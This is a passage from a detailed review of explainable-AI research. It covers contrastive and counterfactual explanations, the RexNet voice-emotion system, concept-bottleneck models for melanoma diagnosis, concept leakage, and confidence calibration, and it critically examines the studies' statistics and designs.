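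They also show why similarity can't replace a test of faithfulness. Across individual pictures, similarity and faithfulness correlated at .18 at most, and the correlation was slightly negative, but not significant, when Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness by deletion. Even this limited use of similarity first requires a reliable measure of faithfulness, and current tests are a weak basis for deciding that two maps are equally faithful.

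If the aim is to find out whether people can interpret a saliency map, it would be better to test that directly. Qi and colleagues asked people to guess a picture's label from someone else's explanation. Researchers could similarly ask people to guess the network's answer from a saliency map, and include pictures that the network gets wrong. For the lighthouse in the field, the best map would be the one that led people to guess "windmill".

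## Explaining by contrast: recognising emotion in a voice

If a network labels a lighthouse "windmill", the user will probably want to know why it didn't answer "lighthouse". This requires a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason one thing happened (the fact, P) rather than a particular alternative (the foil, Q).

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) traces the idea to several philosophers. One of them, Bas van Fraassen, held that every why-question comes with a contrast class, a set of alternatives that did not happen. The bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed at all.

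Under Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q didn't happen. Oxygen helps to cause a barn fire, but it can't explain why one barn burned and the barn next door didn't, because both had oxygen. A cigarette dropped only in the barn that burned can explain the difference.

Miller turned this condition into a formal definition. A contrastive cause pairs the feature values that helped to produce the output with the different values of the same features that would have helped to produce the foil. The definition excludes features with the same value in both cases. In his insect classifier, a bee and a fly both have six legs and five eyes, but the bee has a stinger and four wings, while the fly has no stinger and two wings. The answer to "why a bee and not a fly?" is therefore the stinger and the number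 of wings. If the foil is a beetle, which has two eyes, the answer also includes the number of eyes.

Contrastive questions can also be easier to answer than plain ones. Someone who knows only that the insect has four wings can't fully explain why it is a bee, but can explain why it isn't a fly.

### Three kinds of contrast

Researchers use the word "contrast" for at least three kinds of comparison. The contrasts in the damage assessments compared the same building before and after. A contrast between classes, such as bee and fly, compares two possible labels for the same thing. A counterfactual explanation compares the actual input with a changed one that would have produced a different output. For example, a refused loan applicant might learn that the bank's system would have approved a smaller loan over a shorter term.

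A contrast between classes is nearly the same as a counterfactual when there are only two possible outputs, such as approval and refusal. The two differ when there are more outputs, since someone can describe how anger differs from joy without changing anybody's voice.

People prefer different comparisons in different situations. In the scenarios that Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues tested, people who read about a refused loan favoured counterfactuals and comparisons with other applicants. For a late arrival, participants rated a comparison with an ordinary day's journey about as highly as a complete explanation.

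Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe the standard way to compute a counterfactual. Software starts with an image I and looks for an altered image I′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

(b(I′) − p)² + λ · ‖I − I′‖₁

Here b(I′) is the probability the classifier assigns to the foil for the altered image, and p is the target probability. The first term pushes the image towards the foil. The second adds up the changes to the pixels, weighted by λ, to keep the image close to the original.

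The smallest change that switches a classifier's answer is often a poor explanation, because it may be too small for anyone to see. Delaney and colleagues asked people to create their own counterfactuals for handwritten digits and simple drawings that a classifier had got wrong. People made larger changes than the software did, and their versions were closer to a typical example of the other class.

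### How RexNet explains an emotion

To explain a prediction about sound, software can draw a heat map over a spectrogram, a picture of the sound that shows time and frequency, but few people can read spectrograms. Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, therefore built RexNet, which predicts one of eight emotions from a three-second voice clip and explains the prediction in several ways. They trained it on recordings of 24 actors reading fixed sentences such as "kids are talking by the door", so the words don't reveal the emotion.

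Zhang and Lim modelled the explanations on a psychological account of perception in which people select part of what they sense, organise it into recognisable cues, and interpret the cues by comparing them with examples they remember or imagine.

The selection step is contrastive saliency. A convolutional network makes an initial prediction, and Grad-CAM scores each point in the spectrogram for the predicted emotion (s₁) and for the foil (s₂). RexNet then reduces the score of anything that also supports the foil:

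contrastive saliency = s₁ × (1 − s₂)

Suppose the prediction is "happy" and the foil is "angry". A moment that scores 0.8 for happy and 0.9 for angry falls to 0.08, while one that scores 0.6 for happy and 0.1 for angry falls only to 0.54. The user sees the result as a coloured bar beneath the words.

Newer work applies the same idea to speech translation. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) gives the example of a model that translates the spoken word "curious" as the feminine *curiosa*. An ordinary map marks everything in the audio that contributed to the word, while a contrastive one marks what favoured *curiosa* over the masculine *curioso*. The contrastive map addresses a more precise question, but the user still gets only a highlighted stretch of sound.

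RexNet's second explanation is a synthetic counterfactual voice, meant to sound like the same person saying the same words with another emotion. A generator network produces this new clip from the original and the foil emotion. During training, one network checks whether the new clip has the foil emotion and another checks whether it sounds real. The generator must also convert the new clip back into something close to the original, which encourages it to preserve the words and the speaker.

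A classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of these voices, compared with 12.5% by chance. Zhang and Lim therefore replaced them in the user studies with real recordings of the same actor saying the same sentence with the other emotion.

The third explanation compares the two clips on six cues: shrillness, loudness, average pitch, range of pitch, speaking rate and proportion of pauses. Software measures each cue directly. Shrillness, for example, is the share of the sound's energy above 500 hertz. One small network uses the differences to make the final prediction, and another turns them into the words "higher", "similar" or "lower". A sad voice is typically quieter and less shrill than a happy one, with more pauses.

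The cues therefore contribute to the prediction, which is an advantage over an explanation added afterwards. But the final network also receives the first network's internal summary of the clip, so it might make little use of the cues. The words on the screen are also less closely tied to the clip than they appear. In training, the correct word for each cue came from the typical difference between two emotions across the whole dataset, so "lower" would count as correct for the loudness of a sad clip even if the actor was loud.

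RexNet's final predictions were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% for a similar network without the additions.

### What listeners did with the explanations

In the first user study, 14 people thought aloud as they judged three clips each. Even without explanations, they mentioned qualities such as a flat or shrill voice, and some imagined how a neutral version would sound. They also listened for a rising or falling tone, which RexNet doesn't measure.

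The explanations caused some confusion. One participant thought the saliency bar showed the tone of the voice going up and down. Another disagreed that a happy clip and a surprised one had similar speaking rates. This disagreement could easily arise if "similar" described the two emotions in general.

For the second study, a controlled experiment, Zhang and Lim recruited 175 online workers and excluded 14 who never played a clip. The rest practised on eight clips, with the correct answer shown after each, and then judged 16 more. The researchers hid the AI's prediction in these later trials because people in a pilot study may have copied it. Participants divided 100 points among the emotions, and the main measure was how many points they gave the correct emotion.

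| Explanation | Points on the right emotion, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Contrastive saliency | No significant gain |
| Counterfactual recordings | Marginal gain (p = .016) |
| Counterfactual recordings and cues | Significant gain (p = .0007) |
| All three | No significant gain |

Zhang and Lim ran many tests, so they counted only results with p-values below .005 as significant. They conclude that the recordings helped, particularly with cues, and that saliency did not. The evidence that cues added to the benefit is indirect, because the p-values compare each group with people who had no explanation, not with the other groups.

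Adding the saliency bar removed the benefit, which is also odd. The bar may have distracted people, and one participant seemed unsure how to use so much information. But each group had only about 32 people, so some of the difference may be due to chance. People who saw all three explanations still rated them helpful.

### Did the explanations help because they were human-like?

Zhang and Lim designed each of the three parts to match a stage of human perception, but the saliency bar gave no measurable help, so resembling human perception is not enough to make a part useful. A simpler account is that the recordings gave people something to compare with the clip. One participant narrowed down the likely emotions, listened to a recording of each, and gave the most points to the closest match.

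This is a sensible way to do the task, but it doesn't depend on the network. The recordings came from the dataset, and a plain menu of them might have helped just as much without any AI. Such a menu would rarely be available in practice, since a call centre doesn't have recordings of each customer saying the same sentence in eight moods.

Listeners may also have guessed the answer from the cues. The researchers used only clips that RexNet had classified correctly, so every list of cues compared the right emotion with a wrong one. If the list describes a voice as louder and shriller than a neutral one, the listener can probably rule out "sad" without understanding anything about the network. A study could separate these possibilities by giving one group the same recordings and measurements without any explanation from the AI.

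In real use, some predictions would be wrong. *Beyond saliency* (2025) measured vocal cues in the parts of speech that mattered to a network's predictions. When the network was right, the cues mostly fitted what experts expect, with fearful speech much louder than sad speech. When it was wrong, angry speech was hardly louder than sad speech. A mismatch between the cues and the label could warn a listener of a mistake, although it may be harder to notice in a single clip than in figures for a whole emotion.

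Zhang and Lim expect improved synthetic voices to work better than recordings, because they would differ from the original only where necessary. Delaney's results give some reason to doubt this. If people understand a contrast best through a typical example, an actor's full performance of anger may be more useful than the smallest change that makes a network classify a voice as angry.

### Contrasting the AI's choice with the user's likely one

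RexNet can compare an emotion with any other, but some comparisons will be more useful than others. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) predicted which answer a person would give and used it as the foil.

Participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, but most people would choose resistance training. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and Natalie's liking for group activities.

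To find the foil, the researchers trained a simple model on choices that other people had made without help. It scores each exercise by how well it matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences, weighting these as lay people tend to. The foil is the highest-scoring exercise that differs from the AI's choice. The system then compares the two exercises using weights learned from an expert:

difference = w × g(AI's choice) − w × g(foil)

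For each feature, g measures how well the exercise suits the person and w is the expert's weight. A positive difference is a reason for the AI's choice, a negative one is a reason for the foil, and features with no difference are left out. This is close to Miller's definition, except that the foil comes from a model of people. The language model GPT-4 then turned the differences into sentences.

In the experiment, 628 people answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone. The last five tested what they had learned, and the results below are adjusted for their scores on the first five.

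| Help with the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that drew a contrast with a predicted answer than from one-sided explanations (p = .02). The gain was small, at less than half a question out of five, and the researchers didn't test whether it lasted.

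The choice of foil probably mattered, since a contrast with a random exercise was barely better than a one-sided explanation. But the difference between the random and predicted foils was only marginal (p = .09). The participant's own answer should be the ideal foil, yet it did no better than the predicted one, possibly because people in that group saw a contrast only when they disagreed with the AI.

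Contrast did not improve decisions made with the AI's help. People were right 56% of the time with the predicted foil and 58% with one-sided explanations. When the AI was wrong, both groups followed it 58% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues point out that in these cases the predicted foil was also wrong, and was a less popular choice than the AI's. When the foil was instead the participant's own first answer, it could be right, but people still followed the AI's wrong suggestions 59% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that these explanations may have been more persuasive because they gave reasons directly against the person's own choice.

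### When contrast does not help

Other experiments have found weaker benefits or none, just as before-and-after contrasts had no significant effect on readers of damage assessments. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Some saw a counterfactual describing one slightly different house that would have received a different prediction. Others saw ranges of values that would have changed the prediction.

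People who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than those without an explanation, while the benefit of single values was not quite significant (p = .079). The types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, although Röber and colleagues call ranges clearly superior. None of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house, so any benefit was probably limited to the case being explained.

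In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judging loan applications understood counterfactuals less well than explanations based on the applicant's features. Part of the problem may be that software looks for the closest counterfactual. In a pilot with 20 people, reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64% of cases. A small change in the numbers can take a person a lot of effort to make.

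A contrastive explanation can also answer the wrong question. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) analysed responses from 104 people to six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios, full explanations in two, and neither in the other two. Those who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones, but not significantly more than those who saw no explanation.

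In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The foil was tossing the pancake, so the contrastive explanation left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. It would not have helped anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment.

### Choosing a foil

When a question doesn't include a foil, the simplest default is the model's second most likely answer. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) uses this default. Its method trains a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to separate the foil from other answers for inputs similar to the one in question. It finds the branch that contains the input and the nearest branch that leads to the foil, then reports only the tests on which the two branches differ. The explanations averaged 1.33 tests.

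However, van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the second most likely answer may not be the one the user has in mind. It may also be too similar to the first to make a useful contrast. If RexNet classifies a voice as neutral, the second most likely answer might be "calm", and one participant found the neutral and calm recordings too alike to help.

In Winikoff's example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to get into a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, but if the user asks why it didn't fetch a colleague's card, two are enough: it had its own card and preferred to use it. When the user doesn't name an alternative, his system considers every action that could have replaced the actual one and keeps any reason that matters for at least one of them. This is less likely to leave out the reason the user wants, but it loses some of the brevity that makes contrastive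 explanations attractive. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) instead derives the alternative from conflicts between arguments, which works only in a system that represents its reasoning as arguments.

A model that predicts people's answers, like the one Buçinca and colleagues built, comes closer to what the user may be thinking. It needs a record of decisions people made without help, and an average may fit an individual poorly. The researchers found that people's choices of exercise varied a lot, and they suggest building personal models.

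Asking the user avoids the guesswork, but in Buçinca's experiment, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion felt less competent and less in control than those who saw a predicted foil from the start. A system could instead show a predicted foil and let the user replace it, so that only people with a different question would have to say so.

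## Explaining a melanoma diagnosis in dermatologists' own terms

RexNet may have made little use of the vocal cues it showed listeners. A concept-bottleneck model is meant to prevent this by first predicting a list of features that people have names for, and then basing its decision on that list alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built such a model to tell melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, from a nevus, or mole, and tested its explanations on dermatologists.

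### Similar lines, different diagnoses

Dermatologists examine moles through a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier, and look for known patterns, some of which are easy to confuse. Radial lines along part of a lesion's edge suggest melanoma, while the same lines around the whole edge suggest a nevus. On the palms and soles, parallel lines on the ridges of the skin suggest melanoma, while those in the furrows suggest a nevus. A heat map could highlight the lines in any of these cases, but the dermatologist would still have to work out which pattern the network had detected, if any.

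A map can show which part of an image a network responded to without showing which feature there mattered. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. Suppose a map highlights the lower left of a lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will tend to assume that the network responded to it, but the network may have responded to something else in the same place, such as a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark. This encourages confirmation bias, because the doctor supplies the reason herself and then attributes it to the network. If she finds nothing suspicious in the area, she can't tell why the map highlights it.

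Heat maps are still the usual approach. In *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen used images as explanations, most often Grad-CAM maps, and only eight used text based on dermatologists' concepts. One reason is probably that experts must label hundreds of images with these concepts before a network can learn them.

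### From image to features to diagnosis

A concept-bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, g, turns the image x into scores for the named features, and the second, h, turns those scores into a diagnosis:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = h(ĉ)

Because h never receives the image, anything that influences the diagnosis has to pass through the features. A doctor can also correct a feature, which researchers call an intervention, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

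The melanoma model uses ten signs of melanoma and eight of a nevus. Fourteen dermatologists chose the relevant signs for 3,611 images and outlined where each one appeared. The network learned to predict the signs, and a fixed rule then gave the diagnosis:

ŷ = melanoma if Σₖ ĉₖ ≥ 2, otherwise nevus

The sum includes only the melanoma signs, each counting as 1 if the network detects it and 0 if not. This resembles a checklist that dermatologists already use. However, the signs of a nevus do not affect the diagnosis. If the system diagnoses a nevus and cites a symmetrical pattern, the pattern may well be there, but the system made the diagnosis because it detected fewer than two melanoma signs.

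The training also pushed the network towards the regions that dermatologists had outlined. Its total loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was:

L = L_C + 10 · L_A

L_C penalises wrong features. L_A penalises any mismatch between the Grad-CAM map for a feature, A, and the dermatologists' outline, H. For one feature in one image it is:

L_A = 1 − 2AH / (A + H)

If the map and the outline each cover 100 pixels and share 60 of them, the fraction is 120/200, or 0.6, and the loss is 0.4. This method changes the network itself, whereas HAG-XAI used human gaze only to adjust how saliency maps were drawn. In the resulting network's maps, the average heat inside the lesion was 36 times the average outside it, compared with four times for an ordinary network. Chanda and colleagues accept that their network may therefore miss useful patterns that dermatologists don't know about.

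On the test images, the model had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of melanomas and nevi classified correctly. Naming the features therefore did not obviously reduce accuracy, although each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The dermatologists already knew the correct diagnosis when they chose the signs to explain it, which may have biased their labels in a way these figures can't show. Someone who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may find "grey patterns" in it more readily. The network could then learn to use "grey patterns" partly as another name for melanoma.

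### Three readings of the same lesions

The 116 clinicians who completed the study, nearly all of them dermatologists, first diagnosed 15 images each without the AI's help. They chose signs from the same list and outlined them. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images again, this time seeing the AI's diagnosis. After at least two more weeks, they diagnosed them a third time, seeing both the AI's diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the signs, described the evidence for them as strong or weaker, and outlined the important regions. The researchers used outlines because the dermatologists they consulted found that heat maps obscured the lesion.

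Clinicians had a balanced accuracy of 66.2% on their own, and the AI's diagnosis raised this to 72.3%. The table shows what changed when they also saw an explanation. The averages for confidence and trust combine separate figures for cases where the AI was more certain and cases where it was less certain.

| | AI's diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | .34 |
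| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% | .009 |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | .126 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, out of 10 | 7.5 | 7.8 | < .0001 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis, out of 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 | < .0001 |

The explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy, although they had plenty of room to improve, since copying the AI every time would have scored about 81%. Clinicians did agree with the AI significantly more often. They also agreed with it more often when it was wrong, which would be over-reliance, but that increase could be due to chance.

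Chanda and colleagues report that confidence rose by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%. These figures make the effects look larger than they were, apparently because they average the percentage change for each image. If one score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the average score is still 3. Confidence and trust each rose by only about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The explanations also always came last, so growing familiarity with the task may account for some of the increase.

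Clinicians' trust did not depend on how certain the system was. Their trust averaged 6.95 when the system reported strong evidence for at least one sign and 6.96 when it didn't.

The researchers also measured how far the model and the clinicians named the same signs:

overlap = 2 · shared / (2 · shared + named only by the model + named only by the clinician)

If two explanations each name two signs and have one in common, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap between the model and a clinician was 0.27, and the average between two clinicians was 0.28. The paper describes this as strong alignment. The model agreed with the clinicians about as much as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was low. The median overlap was close to zero, so a typical pair of clinicians had no sign in common for the same lesion. An explanation that suits one dermatologist can easily seem wrong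 to another, even if they share a vocabulary.

When the model and the clinician both diagnosed melanoma, the overlap was 0.46, and clinicians trusted the AI somewhat more when the overlap was higher. For nevi, the overlap was only 0.23, and trust did not rise with it. The model's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", a mole that looks like a melanoma. One annotator had chosen this for most of the nevi, and many participants disagreed with it. It is also a poor explanation because it assumes the lesion isn't a melanoma.

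### The same question with eye tracking

A later study by much the same group did find a gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as each diagnosed 16 lesions, first with an AI's diagnosis and later with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations (P = .013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

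Each dermatologist saw eight melanomas and eight nevi, so one more correct answer raised accuracy by 6.25 percentage points. The average gain of 2.8 points is less than half a correct answer per person. Among the 51 dermatologists who had their eyes tracked by webcam, accuracy rose significantly, from 77.8% to 81.0%. Among the 25 who wore a dedicated eye tracker, it rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. This increase was not significant (P = .31), but a gain of this size could easily go undetected in a group that small.

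A more serious problem is that the dermatologists had already seen every image when they got the explanations. The researchers left at least two weeks between the phases (three on average) and didn't tell participants that the images were the same. They also cite studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before, but acknowledge that those studies were about radiology.

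This makes it less likely that people remembered particular lesions, but they could still have improved through practice. The 2024 study used the same order, and accuracy rose by only 0.9 points when the explanations appeared, so practice may not matter much. But those clinicians had already diagnosed the images twice by then. The researchers could have settled the question by having half the dermatologists start with the explanations.

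The model had changed too. The researchers wanted to train it on images without labelled signs, so they gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs. Here is its balanced accuracy beside that of an ordinary network:

| | Model with explanations | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the same sources as the training data | 86.5% | 83.6% |
| Images from a clinic left out of training | 76.9% | 77.1% |

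With this design, the model no longer derives its diagnosis from the signs it detects. The two outputs share most of the network, so they will usually agree, but the model could diagnose melanoma without detecting any signs of it. The better evidence that such explanations improve accuracy therefore comes from a model that produces them alongside the diagnosis rather than basing the diagnosis on them. These explanations may still help a dermatologist check the lesion, but they are weaker evidence of how the network reached its answer.

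With explanations, dermatologists' eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the AI and 16.7 when they agreed, compared with 19.6 and 14.2 without explanations. Chanda and colleagues reasonably interpret the extra stops during disagreements as mental effort. The increase with explanations is harder to interpret, because there was more on the screen to look at. When the AI was wrong, they found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations, so there is no sign that the explanations made dermatologists examine its mistakes more closely.

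The researchers suggest several reasons why accuracy improved this time. The dermatologists had fewer questions to answer, the model was more accurate, and it showed only its most confident explanation. The last reason fits the finding that RexNet's listeners did no better when they saw all three types of explanation. But the gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points are both small, and the true effects in the two studies may not differ much.

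### Why trust is a poor measure of success

Explanations that people trust more don't necessarily help them make better decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to judge from photographs whether a meal had more than a certain percentage of fat. A simulated AI suggested an answer, which was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either a list of ingredients it had recognised or photographs of four meals it considered similar. The list is much like the melanoma model's explanation, since it names what is in the picture. Sixty-five people used both:

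| | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| People who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted and preferred the list, but they were significantly better at catching the AI's mistakes when shown the similar meals. A designer who relied on trust ratings would have chosen the explanation that left more mistakes uncorrected.

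Another 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of judging the meal themselves. They were equally accurate with both explanations and preferred the one that showed similar meals. So asking people to guess a network's answer from an explanation can test whether they understand it, but it doesn't show which explanation will help them most with a real decision. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task forces people to study the explanations, which they can ignore when making their own decisions. Thinking aloud may have a similar effect, since eight of the 11 people who did so while judging the meals themselves preferred the explanation that showed similar meals.

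These results don't establish that examples are better than named features. The participants were lay people judging food, and physicians reading chest X-rays did worse with a comparison image than with boxes when the AI was right. Ud Din and colleagues found that both concept-based and example-based explanations improved doctors' opinions and decisions in several studies, while saliency maps more often improved only their opinions. They consider the evidence fragile because of the studies' methods.

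Trust in an AI's diagnoses is desirable only if people trust correct diagnoses more than wrong ones. The 2024 melanoma study instead compared clinicians' trust when they agreed with the AI (7.55) with their trust when they disagreed (4.8). This difference is unsurprising because people seldom trust a diagnosis they disagree with.

### When a named feature carries extra information

A model that derives its diagnosis only from named features can still give a misleading explanation, because its score for a feature may contain information unrelated to that feature. This problem is known as concept leakage.

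In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They trained one network to recognise two features, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network to use those scores to tell odd digits from even ones. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the correct value of both features was always "no". The second network should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

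This was possible because the scores were probabilities. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the first network might give the 9 a score of 0.08 and the 0 a score of 0.001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the second network can learn that slightly higher scores tend to go with odd digits. The leak occurred even though the first network was trained separately, without the odd-or-even task.

In a melanoma model, small differences in the score for "grey patterns" could similarly reveal which clinic took the photograph. The explanation would then use the dermatologist's words without their usual meaning. The rule in the 2024 model prevents this because it counts each sign only as present or absent. The rule doesn't help if dermatologists chose the signs with the diagnosis in mind, because the labels themselves would then contain the extra information.

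Leakage also makes it harder for doctors to correct a model. If the score for "grey patterns" carries other useful information, replacing it with a plain "yes" removes that information and may make the diagnosis worse. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that training on probabilities improves the final predictions but makes the features less accurate and interferes with corrections.

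### Preventing leakage or allowing it

The simplest remedy is to turn every score into a yes or no, as the 2024 melanoma model does. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose features had no connection with the answer. A model using probabilities was still highly accurate, while one using yes-or-no features did little better than chance, as it should. But a sign that scores 0.51 then counts as much as one that scores 0.99. To keep some of the uncertainty, the researchers ran the network several times with random parts switched off and averaged its yes-or-no answers.

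*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this remedy as an ad hoc restriction on the information that gets through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features can together carry a lot of information about an image, so a longer list of signs could make leakage worse.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having, because lists of features are usually incomplete and a model that can use only an incomplete list will be inaccurate. In one test, a model trained to identify birds from only 22 named features was 47.6% accurate. A model that also had 500 unnamed values was 73.3% accurate and recognised the named features about as well. Training penalised this second model for wrong answers when all the named features were correct, which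 kept it responsive to corrections.

He also found that the two models gave the most weight to nearly the same named features, and asks why anyone should call only one of them interpretable. A good answer is that 500 small influences can add up. The unnamed values account for a gain of about 26 points, and an explanation that lists only named features leaves them out. He replies that a partial explanation is still useful, which seems right as long as the doctor knows it is partial.

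*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a busy user will correct only a few features, which can make a prediction worse. Suppose a model uses the two-sign melanoma rule, and a melanoma has signs A and B but not C. If the model detects A and C, it has made two mistakes but still counts two signs, so its diagnosis is right. If a dermatologist then removes C, the count falls to one and the diagnosis changes to nevus. It becomes melanoma again only when she adds B.

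That example involves no leakage, but Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can make a model with leakage worse on average, even when it very nearly meets Espinosa Zarlenga's proposed conditions for harmless leakage. His training penalty reduced the harm when users corrected every feature, but not reliably when they corrected only some. Adding a penalty for corrections that made the prediction worse substantially reduced this harm without reducing accuracy.

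*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also tests for leakage directly, by scrambling the features so that they no longer mean what their names suggest. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an existing model that learns its features without human labels leaked strongly.

A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its features, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them, but only because that model predicted its answer from the image instead of its features. The 2025 melanoma model could pass a leakage test for the same reason, so researchers should also check that changing a sign changes the diagnosis.

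## Stating confidence: bird identification and hedged answers

The melanoma system described the evidence for each sign as strong or weaker, but clinicians trusted its diagnoses about equally either way. The word "weaker" may have given them too little to act on. An explanation of damage to a house could express doubt more usefully by giving a probability ("70% likely to be major damage"), a hedge ("this might be major damage") or a reason for doubt ("a shadow covers half of the roof").

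A relief agency could use probabilities to decide which houses to visit first, and later compare them with what the inspectors found. A hedge is easier to read but vaguer, since "might" can mean 30% to one person and 60% to another. A reason can suggest what to do about the doubt, but it can be false even when the probability is about right. For example, the explanation might mention a shadow that had nothing to do with the uncertainty.

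People's explanations are only sometimes a good model for stating confidence. The damage assessors rarely expressed doubt, while the radiologists could hedge separately about what they saw and what it meant.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a classifier identifies ten birds:

| Stated confidence | Birds | Right | Difference |
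|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It averages the differences between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group m by its share of the N judgements:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here it is (5/10 × 0.10) + (5/10 × 0), or 0.05. Ten judgements are far too few for a real test. Five identifications can be 80% or 100% right but never 90%, so the figures in the first row had to differ by at least 10 points.

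Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not help anyone find the mistakes. Another classifier might get the same seven birds right and report 70% for all ten. Its calibration error is zero, but its scores don't separate the seven right answers from the three wrong ones. Telling right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The classifier in the table has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in eight pairs and ties in ten, so the AUC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62. The classifier that always reports 70% has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

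### "Definitely" and "might be"

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues tested whether confident wording changes what people do with an explanation. They asked 136 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with a classifier's answer and an explanation. They used a short test to class 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts.

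Some participants read explanations that described traits such as a yellow belly or a grey head. Others saw the three training photographs most similar to the bird, as measured by the network's features. The accompanying text used confident wording such as "definitely" and "clearly", hedged wording such as "might be" and "appears to be", or neither. The classifier identified half of the birds correctly. The explanation was correct for half of those birds and for half of the birds that the classifier misidentified.

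An explanation counted as "right" if it fitted the species the classifier named, even if the classifier was wrong, so this did not test faithfulness.

The wording did not significantly change how often people adopted the AI's right answers, or how often they kept their own right answers when the AI was wrong (p-values from .58 to .86). One likely reason is that "definitely" was as common with wrong answers as with right ones, so the wording gave no information about whether the AI was right. One participant complained about this.

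The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Each person saw only four explanations in each tone, and the non-experts identified just 6% to 8% of the birds unaided. That works out to at most 46 of their 636 judgements in which they had a correct answer they could keep.

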